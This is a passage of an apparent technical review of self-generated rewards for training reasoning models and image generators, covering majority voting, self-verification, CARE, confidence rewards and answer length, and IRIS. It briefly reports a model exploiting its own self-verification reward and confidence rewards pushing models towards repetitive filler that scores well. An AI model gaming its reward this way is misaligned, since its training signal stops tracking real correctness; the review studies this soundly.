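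The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes another safeguard, TTRL-Guard, which tries to detect when correct answers are disappearing from the vote and intervenes before a wrong majority becomes fixed. The survey notes that such methods reinforce errors less but still base the reward on the model's own answers.

### Asking the model to check its work

He and colleagues also tried a reward from self-verification, in which the model judges whether its own solution is correct. They used Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to write an arithmetic expression that equals a given value. Finding the expression takes some search, but checking it takes only a calculation. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles and tested them on another 1,000.

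Both models became more accurate with self-verification than with a reward for high mean log-probability. Around step 200, the 1.7B model exploited its own checking, and its verdicts became less reliable. Their reliability then recovered, and the true success rate rose throughout. The recovery is encouraging because reward accuracy did not recover in the long voting runs.

He and colleagues class this method with external rewards, because the correctness of a sum doesn't depend on the model. In the experiment, however, the model itself judges correctness and can be wrong. Reward accuracy settled above 0.5, which is a low threshold for a yes-or-no judgement. The base model succeeded with only one of two verification prompts, while the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B succeeded with both, starting above 60% and finishing above 80%.

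The comparison makes self-verification look somewhat better than it should, because mean log-probability was one of the rewards that had led to repetition. He and colleagues did not compare self-verification with voting or self-certainty on Countdown. A short program can check every Countdown answer perfectly. Self-verification would be more useful on tasks where no such program exists, but there the model may find checking as hard as solving.

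### Buying answers to doubtful problems

Wang and colleagues accept that some answers must come from outside and ask which ones are worth paying for. They measure the value of a label by how much it would change the advantages. If $A$ holds the advantages that an answer key would give to a group and $\tilde{A}$ those from the vote, the score is the distance between them:

$$s = \| A - \tilde{A} \|_2$$

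Eight responses might end in 42, 42, 42, 36, 36, 40, 48 and 7, for example. If 42 is right, the majority vote matches the answer key and the score is 0. If the right answer is 50, which no response gave, the key would produce no update and the score is 2.83. If 36 is right, the score is 4.81. A label is therefore most valuable when the majority is wrong but some other responses are right.

Computing this score requires the label, so the method, called CARE, estimates it with two small classifiers that use the model's internal activations, the distribution of answers and the response lengths. The first classifier predicts which votes are reliable. CARE trains on those votes but gives less weight to the less certain ones. The second ranks the remaining problems by the expected value of a label. CARE obtains labels for the highest-ranked problems, up to 20% of the total, and discards the rest.

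Wang and colleagues trained three base models on DAPO-17k for two passes. The table gives average accuracy in percent over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | Votes only | 20% random labels, votes for the rest | CARE, 20% labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 14.9 | 23.2 | 22.9 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.7 | 32.0 | 32.2 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 25.4 | 36.5 | 35.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |

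CARE closes between 55% and 88% of the gap between training on votes and training on full labels. Labelling a random fifth of the problems gains almost nothing if the votes on the rest stay in the training data. Wang and colleagues aimed to maximise the accuracy of a run's best checkpoint, so a later collapse in accuracy doesn't count against a method.

Much of the benefit comes from leaving out bad votes. When Wang and colleagues trained only on the purchased labels, without any votes, every selection method other than CARE improved, including random choice. CARE beat most of these label-only runs, but not all. Training on purchased labels alone is therefore a reasonable first step for a developer who can buy some, and it needs no classifiers. Reliable votes add a smaller benefit, as CARE did worse on all three models without them.

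With the 1.7B model, CARE matched full labelling once it had labels for 40% of the problems. It has the strongest accuracy results of the remedies here but is the furthest from a purely intrinsic reward.

### Collapse as a test of the starting model

Models differ greatly in how long they can train on self-rewards before collapsing. He and colleagues measure this by training a model with votes as the reward and recording the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. This Model Collapse Step is meant to predict how much the model would gain from training on verified rewards. A developer could use it to choose among several starting models without a full training run on each.

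A low value means the vote misleads the model almost at once, and a high value means the model's common answers remain a useful guide for longer. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, and an instruction-tuned version lasted longer. The base models in this comparison had higher entropy than their tuned versions and collapsed sooner. In *No Free Lunch*, by contrast, high initial entropy came with larger early gains. The two findings are compatible, because an uncertain model may gain more from orderly answers in the first few updates and still be easier to push towards repeating the same wrong answer later.

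He and colleagues tested the measure on seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. They compared each model's collapse step with its improvement on AIME 2024 after one training pass through DAPO-17k with an answer key. Models that collapsed later generally gained more. The collapse step also predicted the gains better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1, a common estimate of how much room a model has to improve. Another weakness of pass@k is that guessing will eventually solve any multiple-choice question.

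To save time, the seven runs used settings that hasten collapse, which left the ranking of the models fairly stable. The runs took 662 steps in total and an estimated 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for full training with the answer key, or 5.6 times as many.

The evidence is weaker than seven models might suggest because the models fall into two groups. Three collapsed between steps 14 and 22, and the other four between steps 112 and 195. A strong correlation could largely reflect the difference between these groups, but a developer choosing between two similar models needs to know whether the measure can rank models within a group.

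He and colleagues also list the measure as requiring no correct answers, but computing reward accuracy does require them, because they define it by comparing the rewards from the vote with those from an answer key. This matters little in the intended use, since anyone who plans to train on verified rewards already has a set of problems with known answers.

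## Whether confidence rewards lengthen reasoning in language models

Self-certainty, a confidence reward, has made some language models write longer answers and others much shorter ones, so the reward alone doesn't determine whether answers get longer or shorter. Zhao and colleagues found that answers lengthened when they trained Qwen2.5-3B with Intuitor. In June 2026, Jin and colleagues, a group that includes two of Intuitor's developers, reported that answers became much shorter in a small reasoning model.

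### Longer answers in the Intuitor experiments

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on MATH with three rewards and tracked the average length of the sampled answers. Answers grew most with self-certainty, less with the answer key and hardly at all with the plurality vote. The three runs had the same settings, so the reward probably caused the difference, but each reward had only one run, so chance may have contributed. Self-certainty also generally gave longer answers than the answer key in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, answers lengthened steadily during training with self-certainty.

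Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers instead became shorter during training, as the repetitive nonsense that had made them long disappeared. The same happened when the model was trained with the answer key, so the decline is weak evidence about reasoning.

Models trained with self-certainty often reasoned in prose before filling in the format that CRUXEval-O requires, and they often wrote a plan before the program on LiveCodeBench. To see when this planning appeared, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Codeforces problems and sorted its answers to ten random LiveCodeBench questions by whether they contained no valid code, valid code alone, or valid code with reasoning. Answers without valid code became rarer first, and reasoning appeared later. Each question counts for ten percentage points, so the sample can show the order of large changes but not how common the reasoning became.

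Some of the added text did little to improve the programs. In one printed example, the task is to count the passengers over 60 in a list of coded strings. The model trained with the answer key wrote a correct program immediately, while the model trained with self-certainty listed four steps first and then wrote the same program, line for line. Another example, from update 50 of the Codeforces run, has a five-step plan, a program and a three-part explanation, and ends by stating that the code should work. However, the program would crash on the first map region it had to survey, because it treats the region's four coordinates as a list of regions.

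### From 7,300 tokens to about 1,000

Jin and colleagues used GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 6,753 competitive programming problems. The model's developers had already fine-tuned it on 800,000 reasoning samples. Four runs used confidence rewards: self-certainty, low token entropy, high mean log-probability, and the gap between the two most likely tokens. A fifth run rewarded programs that passed their tests.

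Each update used 64 problems with 16 answers each, sampled at a temperature of 1.0 with a limit of 8,192 tokens. One pass through the problems takes about 105 updates. The learning rate was $1 \times 10^{-6}$, with no KL penalty. The main test was version 5 of LiveCodeBench, with 279 problems and four answers to each.

At update 10, answers averaged about 7,300 tokens. By update 100, the averages were between 731 and 1,049 tokens with the four confidence rewards, and about 5,300 with the verified reward, which was based on test results. Since 7,300 is close to the token limit, many of the early answers were probably cut off before they reached a program, so some shortening was useful. The confidence rewards shortened answers much more than the verified reward did.

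Accuracy rose early and fell later, a familiar pattern. With low token entropy as the reward, it peaked at 16.6% around update 30. With self-certainty, it peaked at 15.2% around update 50 and fell to 9.3% by update 200, when answers averaged 607 tokens. The run with test results had an accuracy of 15.4% at update 100.

Jin and colleagues also report that "reasoning tokens" fell from 12.5 to between 4.2 and 5.3 with the confidence rewards, and to 11.4 with test results. They call this measure a density in one place and a count in another. If it is a count per answer, the short answers contained at least twice as many reasoning words per token as the original long ones. Their repetition ratio, which rose from 0.001 to between 0.017 and 0.030, is a clearer sign of damage.

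Jin and colleagues then tried to repair the models by training them on test results for 40 more updates. The self-certainty model from update 50 reached 15.1% accuracy, no better than a model trained on test results from the beginning, so the warm-up that helped Qwen2.5-3B in mathematics didn't help here. The models from updates 80 and 105 reached only 12.5% and 12.0%. The paper's conclusion that training on test results can't undo a late collapse doesn't hold for all four rewards. After 105 updates with low token entropy as the reward, the same repair raised accuracy to 14.8%, almost as high as the 15.1% reached from update 50.

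With the length limit raised to about 16,000 tokens, models trained with the best of the four confidence rewards scored 14.5% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 15.2% for random rewards and 18.5% for rewards based on test results.

### Short answers that became long again

Jin and colleagues say in their summary that answers became progressively shorter, but in some of their longer runs, answers were near the maximum length by the end. The table gives the average answer length in tokens and the LiveCodeBench accuracy at the end of each run.

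| Reward | 16 answers per problem, no KL penalty | 8 answers per problem, no KL penalty | 16 answers per problem, KL weight 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 607; 9.3% | 3,000 to 3,200; 14.6% | 1,460; 13.0% |
| Low token entropy | 8,100; 13.9% | under 1,400; 13.1% | 1,038; 12.7% |
| High mean log-probability | 8,000; 13.9% | 1,340; 14.1% | 1,170; 14.2% |
| Gap between top two | 8,180; 13.3% | 1,380; 13.4% | 1,170; 14.1% |

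The runs in the first column lasted 150 to 200 updates, while the self-certainty figures in the other two columns come from update 80. The first-column runs used the same settings as the main experiment. If they are the same runs, three of the rewards first shortened answers to about 1,000 tokens, then lengthened them to the limit within another 50 to 70 updates. By the end, the entropy of these three models was almost zero, so nearly every token was predictable from the text before it, as it would be in endless repetition.

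These padded answers were no less accurate than most of the short ones, perhaps because the program came before the repeated text. Sampling fewer answers per problem or adding a KL penalty seems to prevent the growth in length, but some of those runs may have ended before it began.

### Fewer words of doubt

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang and colleagues counted how often models used 14 words of doubt and correction, including "maybe", "check" and "alternatively", and found that they became rarer. This decline is also relevant to reasoning length. Models tend to be unsure of the next token where such words occur, so a reward for confidence discourages them.

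Over 80 updates with self-certainty as the reward, these words fell from 5.4% to 3.4% of Qwen3-1.7B's text on MATH500, and from 0.7% to 0.3% of Qwen2.5-3B's. Zhang and colleagues argue that using fewer of them helps at first, because the model stops rechecking and finishes its answer, but later hurts, because the model commits to its first idea.

One of their examples follows a single problem through both phases. The task is to find the remainder when a polynomial of degree ten is divided by $x^2 - 1$. The untrained Qwen3-1.7B found the correct remainder, $-13x + 3$, after about 2,800 tokens, then compared ways of writing the answer until it reached the length limit. After 40 updates with the low-entropy reward, it gave a short, correct solution. After 80 updates, it used a different method and correctly collected the terms $5x + 7x - 12x - 8x - 5x$, but added them up to $-5x$ instead of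 $-13x$, an error that a quick check would have caught.

The counts support the first half of this account better than the second. In Qwen3-4B, the share of these words stayed near 4.4% from update 20 to update 80 while accuracy on MATH500 fell from 57.1% to 52.2%, so something other than the loss of these words must have caused that decline. The results don't contradict the longer answers in the Intuitor experiments, since an answer can contain fewer expressions of doubt and still be longer if it includes more planning and explanation.

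### How one average can push both ways

None of these papers gives the following calculation, and its numbers are invented. It starts from the fact that self-certainty is an average over tokens. If an answer has $n$ tokens with an average score of $s$, adding $m$ tokens with an average of $c$ changes the reward by

$$\frac{m(c-s)}{n+m}$$

and removing $k$ tokens with an average of $h$ changes it by

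$$\frac{k(s-h)}{n-k}$$

The reward rises when added text scores above the answer's average or removed text scores below it. For simplicity, the formulas treat the other tokens' scores as fixed.

If the reward is the average confidence per token, an answer of 100 tokens that average 20 has a reward of 20. Adding 50 tokens that average 24 raises the reward to 21.3. If the original 100 tokens consist of 80 that average 22 and 20 hesitant ones that average 12, removing the hesitant tokens raises the reward to 22. Both the 150-token answer and the 80-token answer therefore have higher rewards than the original. Making both changes gives 130 tokens and a reward of 22.8, so training could remove doubts and lengthen the answer at the same time.

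The average gives little weight to the effect Zhao and colleagues propose, that detailed steps make the model more certain of its conclusion. If the final answer takes up 5 of the 100 tokens and its score rises from 16 to 24, the reward rises by only 0.4. Adding 11 predictable tokens that score 24 has the same effect. Detailed reasoning could raise the reward further if it also made the model more certain of the intermediate steps, but predictable filler can raise it in the same way.

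Token entropy rewards filler more strongly, because a perfectly predictable token gets the best possible score, zero. If a model adds 7,000 such tokens to a 1,000-token answer with an average entropy of 0.2, the average improves to 0.025. Once a model has learned to repeat itself, it scores best by writing the longest answer allowed. This could explain the late growth in length in Jin and colleagues' runs, since mean log-probability and the gap between the top two tokens also have a maximum that repeated text can reach. Self-certainty has no maximum, so even very predictable text can score below the rest of the answer and lower the average, which may be why answers in the self-certainty run stayed short.

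Other experiments by Zhao and colleagues are consistent with the arithmetic. Qwen2.5-3B's answers quickly shrank when they rewarded raw log-probability, a sum that every extra token lowers. When they rewarded average log-probability instead, Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers became too long and training destabilised. Over two passes through MATH, rewards for low entropy and self-certainty raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy to a similar peak. Under the low-entropy reward, accuracy then declined and the answers became longer.

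### Starting model, prompt, KL weight and training time

If the arithmetic is right, the starting model should matter most, because it determines which text training can cut or add. The word counts in *No Free Lunch* support this. The 14 words of doubt made up only 0.7% of Qwen2.5-3B's text, so removing all of them would hardly shorten its answers. A reasoning model's text contains much more hesitation, so removing it would shorten the answers more.

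Rewarding confidence lengthened answers in one experiment with Qwen3-4B and shortened them in another. In *Self-Aligned Reward*, Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained the base version on mathematics with high mean log-probability as the only reward, which they call entropy minimisation. Average answer length rose from 765 to 1,229 tokens. When Jin and colleagues used the same reward on programming problems, answers became shorter. Their model was evidently the finished reasoning version, since it solved over 60% of the 2024 AIME problems after training. The difference in subject could also have contributed to the opposite results.

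The starting model doesn't fully explain the changes in length. Jin and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned programming model, and its answers became shorter with all four confidence rewards. But when Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on programming problems, it began to add explanations. Training may cut prose from a model that already explains its code and add prose to one that writes only code, but neither group tested this.

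The prompt may also contribute to the growth in length, because Zhao and colleagues' mathematics instructions call for "well-reasoned and detailed responses". However, responses grew less in the runs rewarded by the answer key and by the vote, which used the same instructions. The Codeforces instructions call only for Python code to help with programming problems, yet the model still wrote plans. Zhang and colleagues used nearly the same mathematics instructions as Zhao and colleagues, and they attribute the early improvement in format partly to shorter answers. The prompt probably affects length, but it doesn't determine by itself whether responses get longer or shorter.

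The missing KL penalty explains even less. When Jin and colleagues added one with a weight of 0.005, the value Zhao and colleagues give for their main runs, answers still shrank to between 1,038 and 1,460 tokens. The penalty slowed the change when self-certainty was the reward, while the run that rewarded low token entropy ended with short answers instead of maximum-length ones.

Training time affects answer length within a run, as the late growth shows, but it can't easily explain the difference between the two groups. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B for 58 updates and two larger Qwen2.5 models for 117, and all three wrote longer answers than the versions trained with the answer key. In Jin and colleagues' main self-certainty run, answers had fallen below 1,000 tokens by update 90. The number of training problems also affects when answers shorten. When Jin and colleagues trained on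 only the 279 LiveCodeBench problems, length dropped sharply around update 70, later than the drop began in the main runs.

The starting model is therefore the best-supported explanation of the four, although no experiment has varied it while keeping the data and all other settings fixed. GRPO's division by answer length also influences reasoning length, independently of confidence.

### Length and useful reasoning

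A longer answer may contain more useful steps or just more words. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B wrote its longest answers when trained with self-certainty as the reward, but it was slightly more accurate when trained with the plurality vote, which barely changed answer length.

Han and colleagues' entropy-minimisation run is a clearer case. On a collection of AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, the average answer nearly doubled in length, from 1,281 to 2,556 tokens, while accuracy rose only from 20.2% to 21.4%. On GSM8K, length hardly changed, and accuracy rose by three percentage points.

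Shorter answers can also be more accurate. In one run, Jin and colleagues made three passes of updates over each batch of answers instead of one and changed the clipping limit. Accuracy reached 17.7% with about 3,600 tokens per answer, compared with 15.4% and 5,300 tokens in the main run. With low token entropy as the reward, three passes made answers longer and less accurate, at 8,174 tokens and 8.3%.

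The Qwen3-4B runs are an exception to the general decline. Self-certainty shortened answers less than two of the other confidence rewards did, and the model solved 41.5% of the problems in version 5 of LiveCodeBench, compared with 34.6% after training on test results. On the newer problems in version 6, the two methods scored about the same, at 26.3% and 26.5%. A confidence reward can evidently shorten a reasoning model's answers without ruining them, at least over the 105 updates in this experiment.

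Zhao and colleagues used one benchmark that adjusts for length, AlpacaEval 2.0. A language model compares answers to general requests, and a statistical correction removes the advantage of longer ones. Qwen2.5-3B's adjusted win rate rose from 3.7% to 7.1% with self-certainty and to 6.9% with the answer key. After training, Qwen2.5-7B reached 12.8% with self-certainty and 8.5% with the answer key, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached 12.4% and 13.6%, respectively. These gains can't come only from greater length, but the benchmark measures which answers the judging model picks, so better presentation could account for them.

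### An intrinsic reward designed for short answers

Han and colleagues built a self-reward that is meant to shorten answers without removing useful reasoning. It compares how predictable an answer $a$ is with and without the question $q$. If $\mathrm{ppl}$ is perplexity under the model in training, the self-aligned reward is

$$r_{\text{SA}} = \frac{\mathrm{ppl}(a) - \mathrm{ppl}(a \mid q)}{\mathrm{ppl}(a)}$$

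with values below −1 raised to −1. If an answer has a perplexity of 3 by itself and 1.5 after the question, the reward is 0.5. Text that would be equally predictable without the question earns nothing.

The reward depends on an average over the answer's $T$ tokens:

$$r_{\text{SA}} = 1 - \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid q, a_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid a_{<t})}\right)$$

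A token scores highly when the question makes it much more likely, for example when the answer first uses a name or number from the question. Repeating that name scores low because the earlier text already makes it predictable, so later tokens tend to lower the average. If 100 tokens earn a reward of 0.5 and the model adds 50 tokens that are equally likely with and without the question, the reward falls to 0.37. Under self-certainty, the same 50 tokens could have raised the score.

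Han and colleagues added 0.2 times this reward to a verified reward of 1 or 0. They trained four models on mathematics problems with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that omits its two divisions. The table gives the models' average accuracy and answer length in tokens over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | Verified reward | Verified and self-aligned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 41.5%; 825 | 53.4%; 763 | 54.1%; 602 |
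| Qwen3-4B | 53.0%; 765 | 69.1%; 1,031 | 71.4%; 894 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 35.2%; 850 | 45.9%; 448 | 46.2%; 368 |
| Gemma3-1B | 22.6%; 1,097 | 31.8%; 1,866 | 32.2%; 1,017 |

Adding the self-aligned reward shortened answers by between 13% and 45% without lowering average accuracy for any model. Han and colleagues claim that it improves accuracy by at least 4% over GRPO, but the relative gains in this table are between 0.6% and 3.4%. Results outside mathematics were less consistent. On LogicBench, a test of logical reasoning, Phi-3.5-mini scored 67.6% after training with the verified reward alone and 57.4% when the self-aligned reward was added.

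They also used GPT-4o to label Qwen3-1.7B's answers and check whether the shorter ones still contained backtracking, verification, subgoals and enumeration of cases. The average frequency of these behaviours was 43.4% with the verified reward, 43.0% with the addition, and 40.6% and 41.2% with two kinds of length penalty. The differences are small, but they suggest that most of the text the model dropped was not of these four kinds.

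The self-aligned reward did not work without verification. When it was the only reward, Qwen3-4B's answers shrank to 84 tokens and its average accuracy fell from 53.0% to 21.0%. A few tokens closely tied to the question can receive a high average reward without including the steps needed to solve it.

Other researchers control length more directly, also with verified rewards. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a common reward of $1 - \gamma T$ for a correct answer of $T$ tokens and 0 for a wrong one, where $\gamma$ is a small constant. It reports that simply combining a length penalty with a correctness reward often lowers performance. *Think Right* (2025) found that favouring shorter answers sharply reduced both length and accuracy, so it softened the penalty for answers longer than the median. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) instead encourages longer answers by penalising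 wrong ones that fall short of a target length.

All three methods treat right and wrong answers differently, which a confidence reward can't do. A length penalty added to self-certainty would apply equally to a correct solution and a confident mistake, but it could still help test whether length matters. If Qwen2.5-3B kept its programming gains when such a penalty held its answers at their original length, the longer answers could not have caused those gains.

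## Token-based image generators: rewarding uncertainty, and the longer descriptions that follow

An image generator can write a description of a picture before drawing it, much as a language model reasons before answering. Chen and colleagues train both steps in IRIS, but they reward the model for being uncertain, the opposite of what Intuitor rewards. The images improved, and the descriptions in their examples grew to several times their original length. Chen and colleagues call this growth the emergence of long-form reasoning, but their examples do little to support that interpretation.

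### A description, then a picture

Janus-Pro can write text and generate images, but it can't switch from one to the other by itself. *T2I-R1* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) therefore runs it in two stages. First, the model receives the prompt with an instruction to imagine the details of the picture, and it writes a description. Then it receives the prompt, the description and a marker that starts an image. It predicts image tokens one at a time, each for a small patch, and a decoder turns the finished grid into pixels.

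If $s$ is the description and $x$ the sequence of image tokens, the whole output $o = (s, x)$ has the probability

$$\pi_\theta(o \mid q) = \pi_\theta(s \mid q)\; \pi_\theta(x \mid q, s)$$

GRPO can therefore treat the description and the image as one answer with one reward. Jiang and colleagues take that reward from external scorers. IRIS keeps the two stages and replaces the scorers with negative self-certainty, summed over the text and image tokens:

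$$r(o) = -\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p_t)$$

The model trains on the 553 prompts of GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether an image contains the requested objects in the right number, colours and positions. For each prompt, the model writes eight descriptions and draws one image from each. A description and its image share a score, so the scores for a single prompt don't show whether a good result came from a helpful description or a lucky image. Separating the two effects requires repetition over many prompts.

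### Why the sign changes

Chen and colleagues first measured how external rewards affect a model's certainty. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 5,000 steps on mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers and format, and its certainty about its text kept rising. They also trained Janus-Pro-1B for 1,000 steps on the sum of four image scorers, and its certainty about the image tokens fell. An intrinsic reward that matched these trends would favour certainty in mathematics and uncertainty in image generation.

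Janus-Pro produced plain, uniform images after training for certainty, and more colourful, detailed ones after training for uncertainty. This is probably because a patch of clear sky is easy to predict from the patches around it, whereas fur or foliage could continue in many ways. Repeated text is similarly predictable, and rewards for low entropy have led language models to produce it. Rewarding confidence can therefore favour monotonous output in both text and images. But a mathematics problem usually has one right answer, which confidence may help to identify, whereas many different pictures could satisfy a request for a photo of a dog.

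The measurements are weaker evidence than the contrast suggests. One of the four scorers, HPSv2, predicts which images people find attractive, so the fall in certainty may partly reflect a preference for detail. In the mathematics run, the format rewards would have made the text more predictable even if the answers had not improved. The Janus-Pro curve covers only image tokens, so it gives no reason to reward uncertainty in the description, which is text. For the description, Chen and colleagues argue that uncertainty leads to more varied text, and so to a wider range to select from during training.

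Rewarding uncertainty may not suit other kinds of image generator. In *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards*, Kim and Cho (2026) reward high confidence, which they measure by how accurately a model removes noise from its own images.

### Results against external scorers

Chen and colleagues published IRIS in September 2025 and revised it in January 2026. The revised results for the 1-billion-parameter model are close to those of T2I-R1, which they retrained with four scorers. On T2I-CompBench, which tests prompts that combine several objects and attributes, the score rose from 0.334 to 0.378 with IRIS and to 0.379 with T2I-R1. On WISE, which requires knowledge of culture, science, time or place, it rose from 0.28 to 0.37 with IRIS and to 0.38 with T2I-R1. Fifteen human raters preferred the IRIS image 45% of the time, the T2I-R1 image 42% and the untrained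 model's image 13%. The raters clearly preferred both trained models to the untrained one, but the three-point lead over T2I-R1 is too small to show that IRIS is better.

The revised paper labels its T2I-CompBench figure as overall, but it is only the score for complex prompts. The first version of the paper also reports narrower measures, using the best checkpoint of each run between steps 100 and 800. The table gives a selection, with scores from 0 to 1.

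| Measure | 1B: untrained | 1B: T2I-R1 | 1B: IRIS | 7B: untrained | 7B: T2I-R1 | 7B: IRIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2I-CompBench, colour | 0.492 | 0.792 | 0.795 | 0.652 | 0.802 | 0.792 |
| T2I-CompBench, shape | 0.275 | 0.482 | 0.479 | 0.436 | 0.566 | 0.516 |
| T2I-CompBench, texture | 0.397 | 0.669 | 0.676 | 0.553 | 0.708 | 0.661 |
| T2I-CompBench, position | 0.128 | 0.315 | 0.291 | 0.195 | 0.325 | 0.288 |
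| GenEval, position | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| GenEval, counting | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| GenEval, colour of each object | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Some of these gains are much larger than the gain on complex prompts. With the 1B model, IRIS matched methods that use external scorers on colour, shape and texture, without using any itself. With the 7B model, it improved on the untrained model but scored clearly below T2I-R1 on shape and texture.

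The two benchmarks give different results for colour. The 1B model improved greatly on T2I-CompBench, but its GenEval score for giving each object its own colour stayed at 0.51. T2I-CompBench scores an image using another model's answers to questions about it, whereas GenEval detects the objects, classifies their colours and marks the image right or wrong. IRIS may therefore have raised the T2I-CompBench score without getting more images fully right. The model's counting didn't improve either. If the first version used the same training prompts as the revision, neither skill improved even though the model had trained on GenEval's test prompts.

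In Chen and colleagues' table of WISE results, the 1B model trained with IRIS scores higher than T2I-R1 in biology (0.37 against 0.35) and physics (0.46 against 0.40) but lower in chemistry (0.21 against 0.23). They nevertheless claim that it surpasses T2I-R1 in all three natural sciences, and suggest that the external scorers contain too little scientific knowledge to help in these subjects. With the 7B model, IRIS does not lead in any of the three.

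The claim that IRIS beats single external rewards also has an exception. One of the four scorers is ORM, a multimodal model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its whole prompt. The 7B model scored 0.485 on WISE after training on ORM alone and 0.471 after training with IRIS. WISE combines ratings for consistency with the prompt, realism and visual appeal. The 7B model's consistency rating fell from 0.434 to 0.4205 after training with IRIS, so any improvement in its overall score came from realism and visual appeal.

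### How strong is the external baseline?

T2I-R1 might do better than it does in this comparison. Jiang and colleagues describe four scorers but use only three for their final model, namely HPSv2, the object detector GroundingDINO and the question-answering model GIT. When they added the fourth, ORM, the colour score fell from 0.813 to 0.760 and the score for complex prompts from 0.399 to 0.392. The released *T2I-R1* code accepts any combination of the four, so Chen and colleagues could have used the stronger three-scorer version.

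Jiang and colleagues also give a reason to distrust the score for complex prompts. Training with GIT alone gave the highest score of all the combinations they tried, 0.405. But when eight graduate students ranked images from four of the trained models by appearance, with 3 points for first place and none for last, the GIT model averaged 0.218 and the final T2I-R1 model averaged 2.063. A method can therefore do well on T2I-CompBench and still produce unattractive images, so the rater study by Chen and colleagues is more informative than their near-tie on that benchmark.

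The measured gains also depend on the prompt format. Chen and colleagues found that the T2I-R1 experiments had used the chat format of an older model, Janus, which marks the speakers' turns differently from Janus-Pro. With the right format, the untrained 7B model scored 0.46 on WISE instead of the 0.35 that Jiang and colleagues report. After training on external rewards, it scored 0.50 in Chen and colleagues' experiments and 0.54 in the original ones. The gain from training was therefore 0.04 rather than 0.19, although the different choice of scorers may account for part of the difference. Much of the apparent improvement came from underestimating the untrained model, as it did in several mathematics results.

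Newer methods score higher. *MILR* (Mi et al., 2026) reports 0.63 on WISE by having a model reason in its internal representations while it generates the image. The paper describes this as an 80% improvement, which implies a baseline of 0.35. Jiang and colleagues reported the same score for Janus-Pro-7B with the wrong chat format, so the 80% may overstate the benefit.

### Which part of the reward does the work

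Chen and colleagues trained models with different rewards for up to 800 steps. They tested each model by generating four images per GenEval prompt and rating them with the four external scorers, which they call unbiased because IRIS doesn't train on them. But the models were trained on the same prompts, so the results show only how each reward affects images for familiar prompts.

| Reward for the description | Reward for the image | Result |
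|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Uncertainty | Improvement (this is IRIS) |
| Uncertainty | None | Little effect |
| Uncertainty | Certainty | Rapid decline |
| None | Uncertainty | Similar to IRIS at first, then rapid decline after 200 steps |
| Certainty | Uncertainty | Worse than IRIS |

The improvement depends on the image part of the reward, since rewarding uncertain descriptions alone achieved almost nothing. The description part seems to delay the decline, and Chen and colleagues credit this delay to more varied descriptions. A simpler explanation is that the description part dilutes the image part. The program adds the two parts and GRPO rescales the total to a standard size, so differences between descriptions take up some of the advantage that would otherwise go to images with high uncertainty. If so, a lower learning rate or a random number added to the image reward might delay the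 decline just as well.

Descriptions can help more when the reward depends on the image. Jiang and colleagues trained only the description, only the image tokens, or both. In each case, the reward came from external scorers that judged the finished image. The table shows the 7B model's scores for the three parts of WISE. The last column is the Vendi Score, which estimates how many of ten images generated from the same prompt are distinct.

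| What the training changes | Culture | Time and space | Science | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 6.98 |
| Image tokens only | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 6.26 |
| Description only | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 8.18 |
| Both | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 8.20 |

Training the description alone produced most of the gain on WISE. The contrast with IRIS makes sense, because an external scorer gives higher scores to descriptions that lead to better pictures, while the uncertainty of a description's wording carries no information about the picture.

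These results also weaken the argument that descriptions stay varied only if uncertainty is rewarded. None of Jiang and colleagues' scorers rewards variety, but diversity still rose whenever they trained the description. It fell when they trained only the image tokens.

Chen and colleagues also trained a version of IRIS without descriptions, which drew eight images directly from each prompt. It did consistently worse than the version with descriptions. This supports including a description but doesn't show that the reward improves the description, since an unrewarded one might also help.

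Finally, Chen and colleagues replaced the forward KL divergence with the reverse form, which amounts to rewarding entropy, and the images improved less. The two rewards can rank distributions differently. In the earlier four-token example, IRIS would give a higher reward to (0.70, 0.28, 0.01, 0.01), because it leaves more probability for the unlikely tokens, while an entropy reward would be higher for (0.50, 0.49, 0.005, 0.005), because its two likely tokens are almost tied. It is unclear why the IRIS ranking should lead to better images. Chen and colleagues cite earlier findings that self-certainty measures confidence better than entropy does, but those findings came from text models that were rewarded for certainty or selected by it.

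### From 16 words to 107

Chen and colleagues show how the descriptions for three prompts changed during training. Their lengths in words are:

| Prompt | Step 0 | Step 400 | Step 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer keyboard | 16 | 31 | 107 |
| An orange traffic light and a white toilet | 23 | 46 | 90 |
| A couch below a potted plant | 27 | 48 | 109 |

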